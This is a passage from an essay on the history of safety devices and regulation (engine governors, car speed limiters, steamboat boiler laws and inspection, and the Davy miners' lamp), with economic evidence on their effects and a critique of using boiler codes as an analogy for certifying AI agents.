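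An appendix to the 1882 edition of William Rankine's standard manual on steam engines gave a different explanation. Porter quotes it with scorn, though he adds that Rankine was not responsible for it. If *A* is the weight of the two balls together and *B* is the central weight, the balls hang lower than in a plain governor at the same speed, by the ratio (*A* + 2*B*)/*A*. A given movement of the valve then requires a smaller percentage change in speed. The formula is correct, but Porter had also made his governor spin six times as fast, which divides the height by 36. Much of the added weight only restored the height lost to the extra speed. The appendix also dealt with the speed error, whereas Porter's problem had been hunting.

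In 1868 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, in *On Governors*, treated both problems mathematically. He called Watt's device a *moderator*, because more driving power always leaves the engine running somewhat faster. In his simplest equation the final speed is

*V* + (*P* − *R*)/*F*

where *V* is the normal speed, *P* the driving force, *R* the resistance and *F* the strength of the regulator. Doubling *F* halves the error but never removes it. Maxwell kept the word *governor* for a device with an extra moving part that goes on adjusting the brake or valve for as long as the speed is wrong. It stops only at the normal speed, so no error remains.

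The extra part also makes hunting possible. Maxwell pointed out that a disturbance can grow steadily, die away steadily, swing back and forth more and more widely, or swing less and less. A good governor allows only disturbances that die away. For a design by the engineer Fleeming Jenkin, he proved that this happens when

(*F*/*M* + *Y*/*B*) × *Y*/*B* > *G*/*B*

Here *M* is the inertia of the engine and *B* now stands for the inertia of the governor's moving part. *F* is the push on this part for each unit of excess speed, *G* is the braking it adds for each unit it moves, and *Y* is the drag on it, for example from a weight hanging in a thick liquid. If *F*/*M* and *Y*/*B* are both 1 per second, *G*/*B* must stay below 2. Doubling the drag raises that limit to 6. With no drag, the left side is zero and any disturbance grows. Jenkin had seen this when he adjusted his governor to act faster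 and faster, until it broke into what Maxwell calls "a dancing motion".

Unlike Porter's friction, which made the governor hunt, Maxwell's drag steadies it. Drag in a liquid disappears when the part stops moving, so it can't hold the part in the wrong place as a sticking joint can. Maxwell's theory did not account for friction that makes joints stick.

Maxwell could not solve the general problem. For two governors working together, he found two conditions that were necessary for stability but could not show that they were sufficient. Engineers had already built and used that combination, so mill owners did not have to wait for the theory. Porter had fixed his machine ten years before Maxwell's paper, though he was partly mistaken about why the fix worked.

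### What steady speed was worth

When peaks in an engine's speed cause damage, a governor that restrains them can raise output. Suppose a thread breaks whenever the engine exceeds 100 turns a minute. If the speed varies by 6 per cent either side of its average, the owner has to keep the average down to about 94. A governor that cuts the variation to 1 per cent lets the average rise to 99, so the mill gains 5 per cent in output without the engine exceeding 100 turns a minute.

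Porter's account of selling governors in Manchester in the 1860s fits this reasoning. Cotton spinners there would not buy his governor until he could name another large cotton mill that used one. He got his chance when one mill's governors kept flying to pieces because vibration from their noisy drive gears wore out the arms. Porter persuaded the owner's son to drive the governor with a belt instead. More than three years later, the son credited the belt ("it's all that belt") with raising output by 10 per cent and cutting broken threads by more than half.

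This is one customer's remark, which the man who sold him the governor wrote down some forty years later. The mill may have changed other things in those three years. It had also used governors all along, so the 10 per cent measures the gain from replacing a series of bad governors with a reliable one. Even so, the story supports the idea that better regulation alone was worth money, because the belt added no power and saved no coal.

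The engine that George Corliss of Providence, Rhode Island, sold from about 1850 provides evidence from more mills. In most earlier engines the governor worked a throttle that restricted the flow of steam. Corliss's governor controlled how long steam entered the cylinder on each stroke. The valves shut earlier under a light load than under a heavy one. When they shut early, the steam already inside expanded and pushed the piston the rest of the way.

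Rosenberg and Trajtenberg (2001), in *A General Purpose Technology at Work*, studied the Corliss engine through a petition that Corliss sent to Congress in 1869 to extend his patents. In the petition, users swore that the engine had cut their fuel costs by a third or more. They also praised its regular speed, and one wrote that better regulation had "given us a larger production of cloth". A textile manufacturer in Pittsburgh estimated that he saved $200 a month on fuel and probably another $200 because fewer threads broke.

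These witnesses were customers helping their supplier to keep his monopoly, and some may have hoped for better service in return. Robert Thurston, a leading American engineer who tested such engines himself, is a better witness. He found that the speed hardly changed even when much of the load came on or off. This made the engines suitable for the first electric lighting plants and for rolling mills, where the load jumped each time a piece of hot metal entered the rolls.

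### How much steam changed, and how much the governor did

Rosenberg and Trajtenberg argue that the Corliss engine helped move American industry from rivers to cities. A water mill has to stand beside a suitable stream, but a steam-powered factory can be built near its workers and customers. In 1838 steam supplied only 5 per cent of the power used in American manufacturing. It overtook water by the late 1860s and reached more than 80 per cent around 1900. In New England, which had plenty of good streams, steam overtook water only in the mid-1880s. Factories used twice as much water power in 1900 as in 1850, but steam grew far faster.

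Corliss-type engines provided 15 per cent of American steam power in 1870 and 46 per cent of the steam power in manufacturing by the end of the century. The petition lists 257 buyers in 87 places, 95 per cent of which were urban. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg found that population growth in the north-eastern states between 1870 and 1900 was associated with the presence of Corliss engines and not with water power. But manufacturers may have put their largest engines in places they already expected to grow, and the petition covers only about a quarter of the Corliss-type horsepower then in use.

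Other economic historians have found smaller effects from steam. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg themselves cite Nick von Tunzelmann's 1978 study, which found that by 1800 Watt's engines had saved Britain only a very small share of its national income. Atack, Bateman and Margo (2007), in *Steam power, establishment size, and labor productivity growth*, cite work by Kim that found steam had only a small effect on the growth of American cities, and work by Crafts that found a modest effect on British productivity. In their census data, the share of American manufacturing workers in steam-powered plants rose from 17 per cent in 1850 to just over half in 1880. Plants with powered machinery produced more per worker, but mostly because they had more capital of every kind per worker. Steam seemed to help large factories more than small workshops.

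*‘Mechanization Takes Command’*, by Atack, Margo and Rhode, uses a government survey from the 1890s that timed the making of the same goods by hand and by modern factory methods. On average, a factory operation took 17 per cent of the labour time of the hand method. Steam and water power explained only a quarter to a third of the difference. Much of the rest came from dividing the work into smaller tasks and producing in volume. In one example, two men with hand tools took 118 hours of labour to make a plough, while a factory with 52 workers took under four. The factory split the job into 97 tasks, 25 of which used no steam.

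Rosenberg and Trajtenberg reply to the sceptics that comparing the cost of power leaves out reliability, regular motion and freedom to choose a site. The objection is fair, and of the three, the governor matters most for regular motion. But they also looked for first-hand evidence that steadier engines had led particular industries to improve their products, and admit that they found no "smoking gun".

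None of these studies isolates the governor's effect. Most of the fuel saving came from Corliss's valve gear, which could cut off the steam sharply and let it expand. The governor contributed by adjusting the timing of the cutoff as the load changed. The steadiness came mainly from the governor, though it would have done much less if connected to sluggish valves. Steam power itself made it possible to build in a city. If the Pittsburgh manufacturer was right, steadiness accounted for about half of what he saved by replacing his engine, and that is probably the most that can be credited to the governor in his mill.

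Without governors, engine owners could still have paid someone to watch the throttle, fitted a heavier flywheel, or kept steam for jobs such as pumping, where uneven speed did little harm. The governor therefore amplified steam power most in trades with delicate products or sudden changes of load, and much less elsewhere. It was only partly a safety control, because it stopped an engine from racing when the load came off but did not limit the pressure that burst boilers.

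### The Cincinnati speed governor

A mill governor gave the steam engine more steam when it slowed and less when it sped up, whereas a speed governor on a car only stops the driver from going faster. The car governor also protects people who did not buy the car, such as pedestrians.

In the early 1920s residents of Cincinnati, Ohio, proposed fitting a governor to every car in the city. Cars were killing about a hundred people there each year, and drivers mostly ignored the speed limits. Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks* dates the start of the petition to June 1922, while Salon (2015) dates the proposal to 1923. Both give the limit as 25 miles per hour, and Salon says the governor would have switched off the engine above that speed. The petition had 42,000 signatures, according to a forum post about Peter Norton's book *Fighting Traffic*.

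Supporters told voters that the measure could save their children's lives. Opponents, including the Chamber of Commerce, the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council, warned that it would build "a wall around the city", because no visitor could drive in without a governor. They also pointed out that a driver could defeat the device by coasting downhill in neutral. The opponents raised $7,365.50 from 2,200 donors. The supporters had $1,392.66, all from one manufacturer who had once hit a child with his car.

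Voters rejected the ordinance by 92,427 to 14,012. If the figure for the petition is right, three times as many people signed the petition as voted for the ordinance. Cincinnati Magazine reports 103 deaths from cars in the city that year, 157 in 1929 and 201 in 1934. These figures do not show how many lives the governor would have saved, since the number of cars was growing too.

The car industry took the proposal as a warning. Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* reports that Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, feared laws that would impose "almost unbearable restrictions" on cars. He set out to persuade city people that streets were for vehicles. The American Automobile Association taught schoolchildren to cross only at marked places, and Boy Scouts handed pedestrians cards warning them against jaywalking. Drivers escaped the proposed 25-mile-an-hour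 limit partly because pedestrians gave up the freedom to cross where they liked, and cars became more useful in cities than the limit would have allowed.

### Limits on trucks and cars today

Some vehicle owners choose to limit speed. Modern heavy trucks have an engine computer that can cap their speed, and many American fleets use it to save fuel. By 2016, the bus company Coach USA had limited its vehicles to 68 miles per hour for about ten years. By then, large carriers and their trade association had petitioned the government to make such limits compulsory. They may have wanted safer roads, but a rule would also have stopped rivals from offering faster deliveries.

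In 2016 two federal agencies, FMCSA, which regulates truck operators, and NHTSA, which sets vehicle standards, proposed a rule and considered limits of 60, 65 and 68 miles per hour. Their *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations* (2025) describes the proposal and its end. At 65 miles per hour, the agencies expected to save 63 to 214 lives a year, worth $716 million to $2.4 billion, and another $848 million in fuel and emissions. They estimated annual costs of $209 million to $1.561 billion, depending on the speed chosen. On these figures, even the lowest total benefit at 65 was slightly above the highest cost at any of the three speeds.

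When the truck agency revived the plan in 2022, it received more than 15,000 comments opposing it and about 300 expressing some support. The association of owner-drivers objected that slower trucks would cover fewer miles and earn less. A driver who is paid by the mile and slows from 70 to 65 on an open road earns about 7 per cent less an hour. Owner-drivers also keep the money they save on fuel, so the association's opposition suggests that its members valued the lost time more. Others feared that cars would run into the back of slower trucks, or that truckers would speed on local streets to make up time, an example of offsetting behaviour.

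The agencies withdrew the proposal in July 2025. They said the safety case was not clear enough, the rule might override state powers, and automatic emergency braking might prevent many of the same crashes. They had estimated how much less severe crashes would be under the limit, but never how many it would prevent or cause. The decision was also political. FleetOwner links it to two executive orders by President Trump, and Trucking Dive quotes Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy calling the plan "the absurd speed limiters rule". Fleets can still limit the speed of their own trucks.

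The European Union has gone further, but so far its system leaves the decision to the driver. Since 2024 every new car has had to carry *intelligent speed assistance*, which recognises the local speed limit and warns a driver who exceeds it. According to *Евросоюз нашел способ бороться с лихачами на дорогах* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Российская газета, many drivers switch the warning off. Because drivers can do this, the warning is little burden to them, but it protects other people only if they leave it on.

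In July 2026 the European Commission was reportedly considering a version of speed control that could cut engine power (Petrík, 2026, *Pípanie bola len predohra*, in a Slovak business daily). *EU Wants To Slow Down Fast Drivers Using Satellites In Orbit* (Hughes, 2026) gave 2030 as the earliest date for it. In August, the Ukrainian report *Любителів швидкої їзди в принципі позбавлять такої можливості в ЄС* (Закон і Бізнес, 2026) described the system as still under study. A car with the system would slow down by itself on entering a 30 km/h zone.

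Some governments are imposing speed limiters only on drivers with a record of speeding. Judges in Virginia can order a limiter, as Carscoops' *Caught Doing 100 MPH In Virginia* (2026) reported in July. Illinois passed a similar law in June for drivers who commit two serious speeding or reckless driving offences within a year. Most of them will have to pay for the device themselves, according to *New Illinois law will require speeders to install limiters in vehicles* (Neveau, 2026). In Britain, where police caught more than 270,000 people in a year driving above 40 mph in 30 mph zones, campaigners want compulsory limiters for repeat offenders, according to *Stop dangerous drivers with compulsory speed limiters in their cars* (Jervis, 2026).

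The Illinois law offers the limiter as an alternative to suspending the driver's licence. A car with a limiter is less useful than an ordinary car to someone who wants to speed. But a driver who would otherwise have lost the licence can still get to work, so the law makes the car more useful to that person.

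## Boiler safety valves, inspection and codes

A steam boiler that burst could kill everyone near it, and engine governors did not limit boiler pressure. Americans tried to prevent explosions with federal steamboat laws from 1838, private inspection from 1866, and state laws and an engineering code after a factory disaster in 1905. Travel on the western rivers became far safer per mile, partly because of the second federal law. But American factories installed most of their steam power before the code existed, so the code cannot explain why steam spread.

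### Why high pressure was useful and dangerous

The force on an engine's piston is the pressure difference across it multiplied by its area. Producing 10,000 pounds of force requires a piston 36 inches wide at 10 pounds per square inch (psi), but only 11 inches wide at 100 psi. A high-pressure engine can also release its used steam into the air, which saves the weight of the condenser that Watt's engines needed.

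High pressure can save fuel too. Turning cold water into steam at 100 psi takes less than 4 per cent more heat than at atmospheric pressure, and the steam can do much more work as it expands. Steamboat owners on the Mississippi and its tributaries cared less about saving fuel, because it was plentiful there. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the steamboats' engines as crude but well suited to a region short of capital and skill.

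A typical boiler on these boats was a cylinder of quarter-inch wrought iron, 42 inches across and about 32 feet long. Steam at pressure *p* tries to split a cylinder of diameter *D* and thickness *t* along its length, and stretches the metal with a stress of

*pD*/(2*t*)

At a boiler pressure of 110 psi, the stress in the plate is 9,240 psi. Sound wrought iron breaks at roughly 50,000 psi, so a new boiler had a good margin. But rivet holes weakened the seams, and rust could halve the thickness of a plate, which doubled the stress.

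Low water was a worse danger. Water kept the boiler's iron cool, and the fire soon overheated and weakened any iron the water no longer covered. On early boats the main engine drove the pump that fed the boiler, so the pump stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept the fires going at the dock to save time, so the water level fell, and most explosions happened at or near docks.

A boiler explodes when it tears because its water is far above the normal boiling point. At 110 psi the water is at about 173°C. When the shell tears and the pressure drops, about a seventh of the water turns to steam almost at once, and that steam takes up some 1,600 times as much space as the water it came from.

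### The safety valve and the fusible plug

A safety valve is a lid over a hole in the boiler. A weight on a lever holds the lid down until the steam pushes hard enough to lift it and escape. If the lid has area *a* and the lever multiplies the weight *W* by *k*, the valve opens at

*p* = *kW*/*a*

If a safety valve's lid has an area of 10 square inches and is held down by a 100-pound weight on a lever that multiplies the force tenfold, steam escapes at 100 psi. Anyone can raise that limit to 150 psi by adding 50 pounds to the weight.

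Crews had a motive to overload safety valves, because escaping steam does no work and a boat with more pressure could outrun its rivals. According to Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872), a British parliamentary committee proposed in 1817 that each boiler have two valves set to open at a third of the test pressure, with penalties for exceeding that limit. The practice continued long afterwards, and in 1890 *The Locomotive*, an American boiler insurer's magazine, still had a regular heading for overloaded safety valves in its monthly table of defects.

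Carelessness could also make a valve useless. *Why programs fail and get hacked* (2005) quotes the historian Richard Hills's account of an explosion at Greenwich in 1803. The boy in charge had gone fishing for eels, and a labourer shut down the engine but left the safety valve closed.

A fusible plug, a piece of soft metal such as a lead alloy, protects a boiler against low water. It sits in the part of the boiler above the fire, and water on the other side keeps it cool. If the water drops too far, the plug melts and lets steam out, which lowers the pressure and warns the crew. A safety valve might stay shut in the same emergency, because overheated iron can fail at the boiler's ordinary pressure.

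### The steamboat acts of 1838 and 1852

The steamboat Moselle held the record for the fastest trip between Cincinnati and St Louis. In April 1838 all four of its boilers exploded just after it left a Cincinnati dock, and about 150 people died or went missing. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law-review note on lessons for AI regulation, describes the public anger that helped produce the first federal steamboat safety act that July.

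The act was weak. Owners had to pay an inspector $5 to examine their boilers twice a year, and these fees were the inspector's only pay for the work. Congress set no standard for a safe boiler, so many inspections were perfunctory and some were fraudulent. The act also made an explosion evidence of negligence in court, but few victims sued, partly because many owners could not afford to pay damages.

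In August 1852 the U.S. Congress passed a much stricter act, which denied papers to passenger boats that did not comply. Government inspectors filled each boiler with water once a year and raised the pressure to one and a half times its working level. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler fails this *hydrostatic test* without exploding. The act capped working pressure at 110 psi and required licensed engineers and pilots, stamped iron plate, enough feed water, and safety valves, one of them in a locked case. It banned crews from loading or obstructing the valves.

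Langlois and colleagues estimated how often boilers exploded for each mile that passengers and crew travelled on the western rivers. Combining their yearly rates with their mileage estimates gives these averages:

| Years | Federal law | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838 | None until July 1838 | 26 | about 270 |
| 1839–1852 | Act of 1838 | 9 | 92 |
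| 1853–1860 | Act of 1852, in force from January 1853 | 2.3 | 28 |

In the second act's first year, observers had no such rates and disagreed about whether the act worked. A letter in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* said that no passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries since January. Scientific American's *Steamboat Accidents*, however, reported that a boat's burst flue had killed at least seven people on the Hudson.

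### Did the law or the market make boats safer?

In the classic account, "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966), the historian John Burke argued that the unregulated system had failed. Deaths on the rivers and pressure from people who understood the technology gradually discredited the belief that "the enlightened self-interest of an entrepreneur sufficed to guarantee public safety". Federal regulation then improved from one act to the next.

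Langlois and colleagues call this "a kind of Whig history", a story of steady progress towards the present. They argue that boats were already becoming safer without effective regulation, and credit much of the improvement to thousands of small changes by boilermakers, mechanics and crews. *High-Pressure, Part I* (2022) also stresses this collective work. Better tools, for example, let workers bore consistent holes in iron plates and make matching rivets, so they didn't have to fit each one by hand.

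One of the most important improvements was the *doctor pump*, which fed water to the boiler even when the boat had stopped. It came into wide use just before the 1852 act. In 1832 Congress had considered banning crews from raising steam at a stop without enough water, but the bill failed. The pump removed much of the danger and still let crews save time by staying under steam, so it amplified the technology in a way that a ban on steam at the dock could not.

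The economists then tested whether explosions per person-mile fell when each act took effect, controlling for the passing of time, the age of the fleet and the number of people on each boat. They never found a significant effect for the 1838 act. In their main model, the 1852 act was associated with about 65 per cent fewer explosions than the trend would have produced, and in a second model with about 80 per cent fewer.

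They also projected the explosion rate to 1860 from the trend before 1852. Multiplied by the mileage, the projected rate gives about 131 explosions from 1853 to 1860, whereas 47 occurred. Explosions in the previous period had killed about ten people each, so the difference represents more than 800 lives. The projected rate was more than four times the actual rate in 1853 and 1.7 times in 1860. If the projection is right, the act made a large improvement happen some years earlier than it otherwise would have.

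New technology could account for part of that drop, since doctor pumps, glass water gauges and stronger boiler heads all spread at about the same time. But the economists found no significant drop when they treated the act as if it had passed in 1848 or 1850. The timing therefore favours the act as the explanation, and their results support Burke on the 1852 law more than their criticism of him suggests.

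The earlier decline is also less steady than they describe. The rate stayed between 20 and 26 explosions per billion person-miles from 1833 to 1838, then fell to 10 in 1839 and did not rise above 15 again. In a model with a steady downward trend, the trend could account for much of a sudden fall like this, so the lack of a significant effect for the 1838 act is not strong evidence that it did nothing. Still, inspections were so poor that something else may have caused the fall. Explosions per mile declined a little between 1839–45 and 1846–52, but deaths per mile rose from 77 to 101 per billion. Burke's picture of a system in trouble fits 1846–52 better than the earlier years.

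Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules. After an explosion in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study boilers. Historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research. Between 1831 and 1836 the institute's team blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water in a boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and showed that a boiler could explode without a sudden rise in pressure. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and confusion persisted on the rivers. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents included long extracts in a report that had 10,000 copies printed.

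This explanation is plausible, but the statistical models include no measure of research, so they cannot show that it mattered more than inspection. The research was also government work, so it is an awkward example of the market correcting itself.

Demand for steamboat travel grew rapidly before the boats became much safer. Travel on the western rivers grew fortyfold between 1825 and 1852, from about 50 million to 2 billion person-miles a year. It more than doubled in the eight years before the strict act took effect and grew by only 36 per cent in the next eight, when the boats were much safer. Railways were expanding by then, so the slowdown does not show that the act held steamboats back. But it also does not support the idea that distrust of boilers had been keeping passengers away before the act.

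The data also stop before the worst disaster, the explosion of the Sultana near Memphis in April 1865. The boat was carrying more than 2,400 people, and over 1,700 died, about three times as many as in all the western boiler explosions from 1853 to 1860. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* reports that a boilermaker had reluctantly patched a boiler that needed a larger repair, and that officials let the overloaded boat sail. The note attributes these failures to divided and corrupt enforcement, which Congress tried to correct in 1871 by creating a central inspection service.

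### Hartford and inspection by an insurer

The steamboat acts did not cover factory boilers. According to Munich Re, whose group includes the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, boilers exploded almost once every four days in the 1850s, and factory owners assumed they would lose a worker or two. Members of a discussion club in Hartford, Connecticut, thought the explosions were preventable, and some of them helped found Hartford Steam Boiler, which began insuring boilers in 1866 on condition that it could inspect them.

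Hartford had to pay when an insured boiler exploded, so unlike the earlier $5 inspectors, it had a reason to look for defects. In January 1871 its inspectors examined 1,030 boilers and found 163 dangerous defects, roughly one for every six boilers, according to a report reprinted in HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (2023).

A rough national explosion rate can be calculated from 1880. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reports that Hartford recorded 170 explosions that year, which killed 259 people. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* gives 159 explosions. Hopkins and Bond's *Power Comparative Summary 1870 To 1900* gives census figures of 56,483 steam engines in manufacturing in 1880 and 91,403 in 1890. Using Hartford's count, the 1880 rate was 3.0 explosions per 1,000 engines. The Locomotive had counted 144 explosions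 in 1889 by the end of October. At that pace, the year's total would have been about 173, or 1.9 per 1,000 of the engines counted in 1890.

These rates are inexact because the explosions include boilers outside factories, such as those on threshing machines, and one engine could have several boilers. Even so, explosions hardly increased while the number of factory engines rose by 62 per cent. The risk per boiler probably fell by about a third, nearly two decades before Massachusetts passed its boiler law.

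Hartford's contribution is harder to judge. *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, an actuarial paper, reports that inspection reduced the *loss ratio*, the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims, and warns that any large saving on inspection could cost far more in claims. This is good evidence that inspection saved the insurer money. But better boilers could also explain a national decline, and comparing insured with uninsured boilers would introduce a selection effect, since careful owners were more likely to buy insurance and Hartford could refuse bad risks.

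### The boiler code and the growth of steam power

On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 workers and injuring 150. The factory had fired up an old backup boiler while the newer one was being repaired. Massachusetts passed a boiler inspection law in 1907. ASME's founders in 1880 had mainly wanted to exchange technical information and meet socially, but in 1911 the society set up a committee, and in 1914 it published its Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code. In states that adopted the code, a boiler could not legally run until an independent inspector had approved it.

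Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist, uses this history in flyingpenguin's *No Brakes, No Speed* (2026) to argue that AI agents should require independent certification before deployment. He writes that "steam power scaled after the regulation code", because owners, insurers and towns could then trust boilers they had not built themselves. He calls the years of frequent explosions "the slow regime".

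The figures for American factories contradict this. Fenichel (1966), in *Growth and Diffusion of Power in Manufacturing, 1838–1919*, compiled their installed steam power from official counts:

| Period | Steam power at start and end (thousand horsepower) | Average growth per year | Main controls on factory boilers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1838–1869 | 36 to 1,216 | 12.0% | Few; Hartford inspections from 1866 |
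| 1869–1899 | 1,216 to 8,741 | 6.8% | Inspection of insured boilers |
| 1899–1909 | 8,140 to 14,199 | 5.7% | Massachusetts law from 1907 |
| 1909–1919 | 14,199 to 17,038 | 1.8% | ASME code from 1914, in states that adopted it |

The two figures for 1899 differ because the census changed which workshops it counted, and the 1919 figure includes steam turbines. By 1909, five years before the code, factories already had more than 80 per cent of the steam power they would have in 1919. Steam's share of factory power had peaked in 1899, and its large effect on output per worker also came before the code. Atack and his co-authors attribute 22 to 41 per cent of the growth in labour productivity in American manufacturing between 1850 and 1880 to the spread of steam.

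Growth slowed after 1909 largely because factories turned to electricity, so the slowdown is not evidence that the code constrained steam. The factory figures also leave out the steam that power stations used. The electricity factories bought rose from 1.7 million horsepower in 1909 to 9.3 million in 1919, and steam turbines generated much of it. Atack and Bateman show in *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment* that factories also generated the current for nearly two-thirds of their electric motor capacity themselves in 1909. Ottenheimer's argument would be stronger if he applied it to the large power-station boilers of the following decades, which had to run reliably for thousands of customers.

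A code could also help in ways that do not depend on when steam power first grew. A manufacturer could sell the same design in every state that adopted the code, and buyers and insurers could check a boiler against a common standard instead of judging each maker's reputation. ASME says the code is meant to protect life and property while giving equipment a long useful life. All of this would make boilers cheaper to insure or more reliable, which is a form of amplification. Ottenheimer does not measure these gains, though, and he gives no figure for his claim that Hartford's inspected boilers failed at "a fraction of the base rate."

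His account also assumes that explosions slowed the adoption of steam by destroying trust. But in 1880 there were about three explosions per 1,000 engines, so an owner's risk in any one year was small, while he benefited every day from power that was cheaper or available where he needed it. Workers faced much of the danger without sharing equally in the profit, and the people with the most to gain from inspection were often not the ones who decided whether to buy a boiler. Factories could therefore keep buying engines while boilers killed hundreds of people a year.

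## The miners' safety lamp and the opening of more dangerous seams

A miners' safety lamp is an oil lamp with its flame enclosed, usually by wire gauze, so that it doesn't ignite the gas in a coal mine. Humphry Davy, a London chemist, and George Stephenson, a colliery engineer near Newcastle, each built one in the autumn of 1815. The lamp let mine owners in north-east England reach coal that had been too dangerous to work. But recorded deaths from explosions rose by a fifth over the next eighteen years, and people have argued ever since about whether the lamp made miners safer.

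### Firedamp and wire gauze

Miners called the gas that seeps out of coal *firedamp*. It is mostly methane, and air containing roughly 5 to 15 per cent methane explodes when it meets a flame. The explosion leaves a suffocating mixture called *afterdamp*. John Buddle, the leading colliery manager in the north-east, estimated in 1813 that the fire itself caused only a quarter of the deaths.

Before the lamp, miners used candles or, in gassy places, a *steel mill*, a steel wheel that threw off sparks when turned against a flint. The mill gave a feeble light, needed two people working in turns, and could still ignite the gas. In May 1812 an explosion at Felling colliery, near Gateshead, killed 92 men and boys. People in nearby Sunderland formed a society to prevent such accidents, and in 1815 it asked Davy for help.

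Davy found that an explosion would not pass through a narrow metal tube, even a very short one, if the opening was small enough. Wire gauze is a sheet of such openings. A flame spreads by heating the gas next to it until that gas ignites. The wires absorb enough of this heat that the gas outside stays too cool to burn, while air and light pass through. Buddle's standard gauze had 784 holes per square inch, or 28 in each direction. Davy wrote that he could now confine flame "like a bird in a cage" (letter quoted in James, 2015, *Safety Underground*).

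Stephenson began with a different idea. He let air into his lamp through small tubes at the bottom, and expected the burnt air above the flame and the fresh air rushing in below it to keep an explosion inside. Galloway (1898), in *Annals of Coal Mining and the Coal Trade*, considers this theory mistaken and calls the claim that Stephenson came first "preposterous". James thinks Stephenson and Davy almost certainly worked independently.

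The flame also showed how much gas was in the air. It grew longer and changed colour as the firedamp increased, and in an explosive mixture the wick went out while the gas burned inside the gauze. Adams, in *Humphry Davy and the Murder Lamp*, calls the lamp "first and foremost a methane detector", and pit deputies kept carrying one for that purpose after mines had electric light. Miners had long watched candles for the same signs, but a candle could ignite the gas. By 1835 managers in the north usually withdrew their men when gas burned inside the lamps, but some miners in Yorkshire worked for hours with the gauze red hot.

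### How the lamp failed

The lamp's main weakness was moving air, which could drive the flame through the gauze. Davy warned colliery managers about this in September 1816. In a demonstration at Lambton colliery, Buddle held a lamp in a strong jet of firedamp until the gauze glowed and the gas outside exploded. Davy told the managers to shield part of the gauze in such currents.

In 1822 the inventor Goldsworthy Gurney found that flame passed through the lamp's gauze when an explosive mixture moved at 5 feet a second. Buddle's usual ventilating current moved at 3 feet a second, below that speed, but a miner walking into it at 3 miles an hour would expose his lamp to air moving at 7.4 feet a second. Faster ventilation cleared gas from the mine, but it also made the lamp less safe wherever gas remained.

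Murray and Silvestre, in *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900*, explain that the first lamps were designed for still air and became obsolete as mines installed mechanical fans. Yet in 1868 nearly all British safety lamps were still variants of the early designs. The Science Museum Group's *Safety lamp* reports that a Royal Commission, which sat from 1879 to 1886, found many mines still using the older types and stressed how unsafe they were.

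Damage could also make the lamps unsafe. The gauze rusted quickly in damp mines, and Stephenson's lamp lost its protection if the glass broke, as Grace's Guide notes. Buddle carried a small lens to check the number of holes in the gauze.

The Davy lamp also gave only about a quarter of the light of a candle. Managers in some districts had to pay miners extra to use it, and miners unscrewed the top to see better. Buddle said in 1829 that hardly a month passed without a punishment for misusing a lamp. When magistrates sentenced a man at Benwell colliery to three months in prison for removing the top, his friends asked Buddle to plead for him. Buddle let the other pitmen decide, and they chose to have him serve the full term. Even a lamp in perfect order may have led to deaths, because men who could not see well were more likely to have other accidents. The Engineer's *May 1866 lighting the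 way for mine safety* describes a report that attributed many deaths to the poor light.

Safety lamps did not cause every explosion in the mines that used them. Managers thought they needed gunpowder to mine hard coal profitably, and saw little point in enclosing the flame where men were blasting. They therefore kept candles in much of the mine and used lamps mainly in the most dangerous parts. In June 1835 an explosion at Wallsend colliery killed 102 people, 75 of them boys. Investigators concluded that a man blasting the roof had taken a naked light too close to old workings full of gas. Critics nevertheless cited the disaster as a failure of the Davy lamp.

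### Reopened pits and neglected ventilation

Miners in the north-east first cut passages through a seam and left pillars of coal to hold up the roof. Taking out the pillars later was much more dangerous, and in gassy mines owners had abandoned many of them. The safety lamp let miners reach this coal. Walker colliery closed in 1811, when its owners had taken all the coal they could by the light of candles and steel mills, and reopened with Davy lamps in 1817. It was still working when Galloway wrote eighty years later. Owners also recovered abandoned parts of Wallsend, Hebburn, Jarrow and other collieries.

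A simple Davy lamp cost five or six shillings. Buddle told a House of Lords committee in 1829 that without it these mines "could not now have been in existence at all". But he also said that the loss of life had been "nearly about the same" over the previous 34 years, although the lamp had been in use for a little under half of that time. He explained in *Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee* that miners had gone into more dangerous places with the lamp. The owners chose this extra risk, a form of offsetting behaviour, but the miners bore most of it.

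Buddle had an interest in defending the collieries he managed, and he later opposed government inspectors. His admission that deaths had not fallen is therefore more convincing than his claim that the mines had no alternative to the lamp. Better ventilation might have made some of them workable without it.

A committee in South Shields, formed after an explosion in 1839, concluded that owners had relied on lamps "beyond all reasonable bounds" and had neglected ventilation, which mattered far more. The Spectator's *Report of the South Shields Committee on Accidents in Coal-Mines* (1843) describes one colliery where a single shaft less than 14 feet wide ventilated at least 70 miles of passages. Owners had saved money by not sinking more shafts.

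Evidence from Wallsend colliery supports the charge of neglect. In 1835 the mine, which Buddle managed, had about 5,000 cubic feet of air a minute, less than the 5,400 to 7,200 that was his standard for a gassy mine in 1813. But the lamp was not the original reason for such low standards, because two years before Davy invented it, Buddle believed that more mechanical ventilation would not prevent explosions. Ventilation also improved in some places after the lamp arrived. Managers on the River Wear began to use much larger volumes of air in the 1820s, and by 1829 Buddle thought one of his own collieries needed 18,000 cubic feet a minute.

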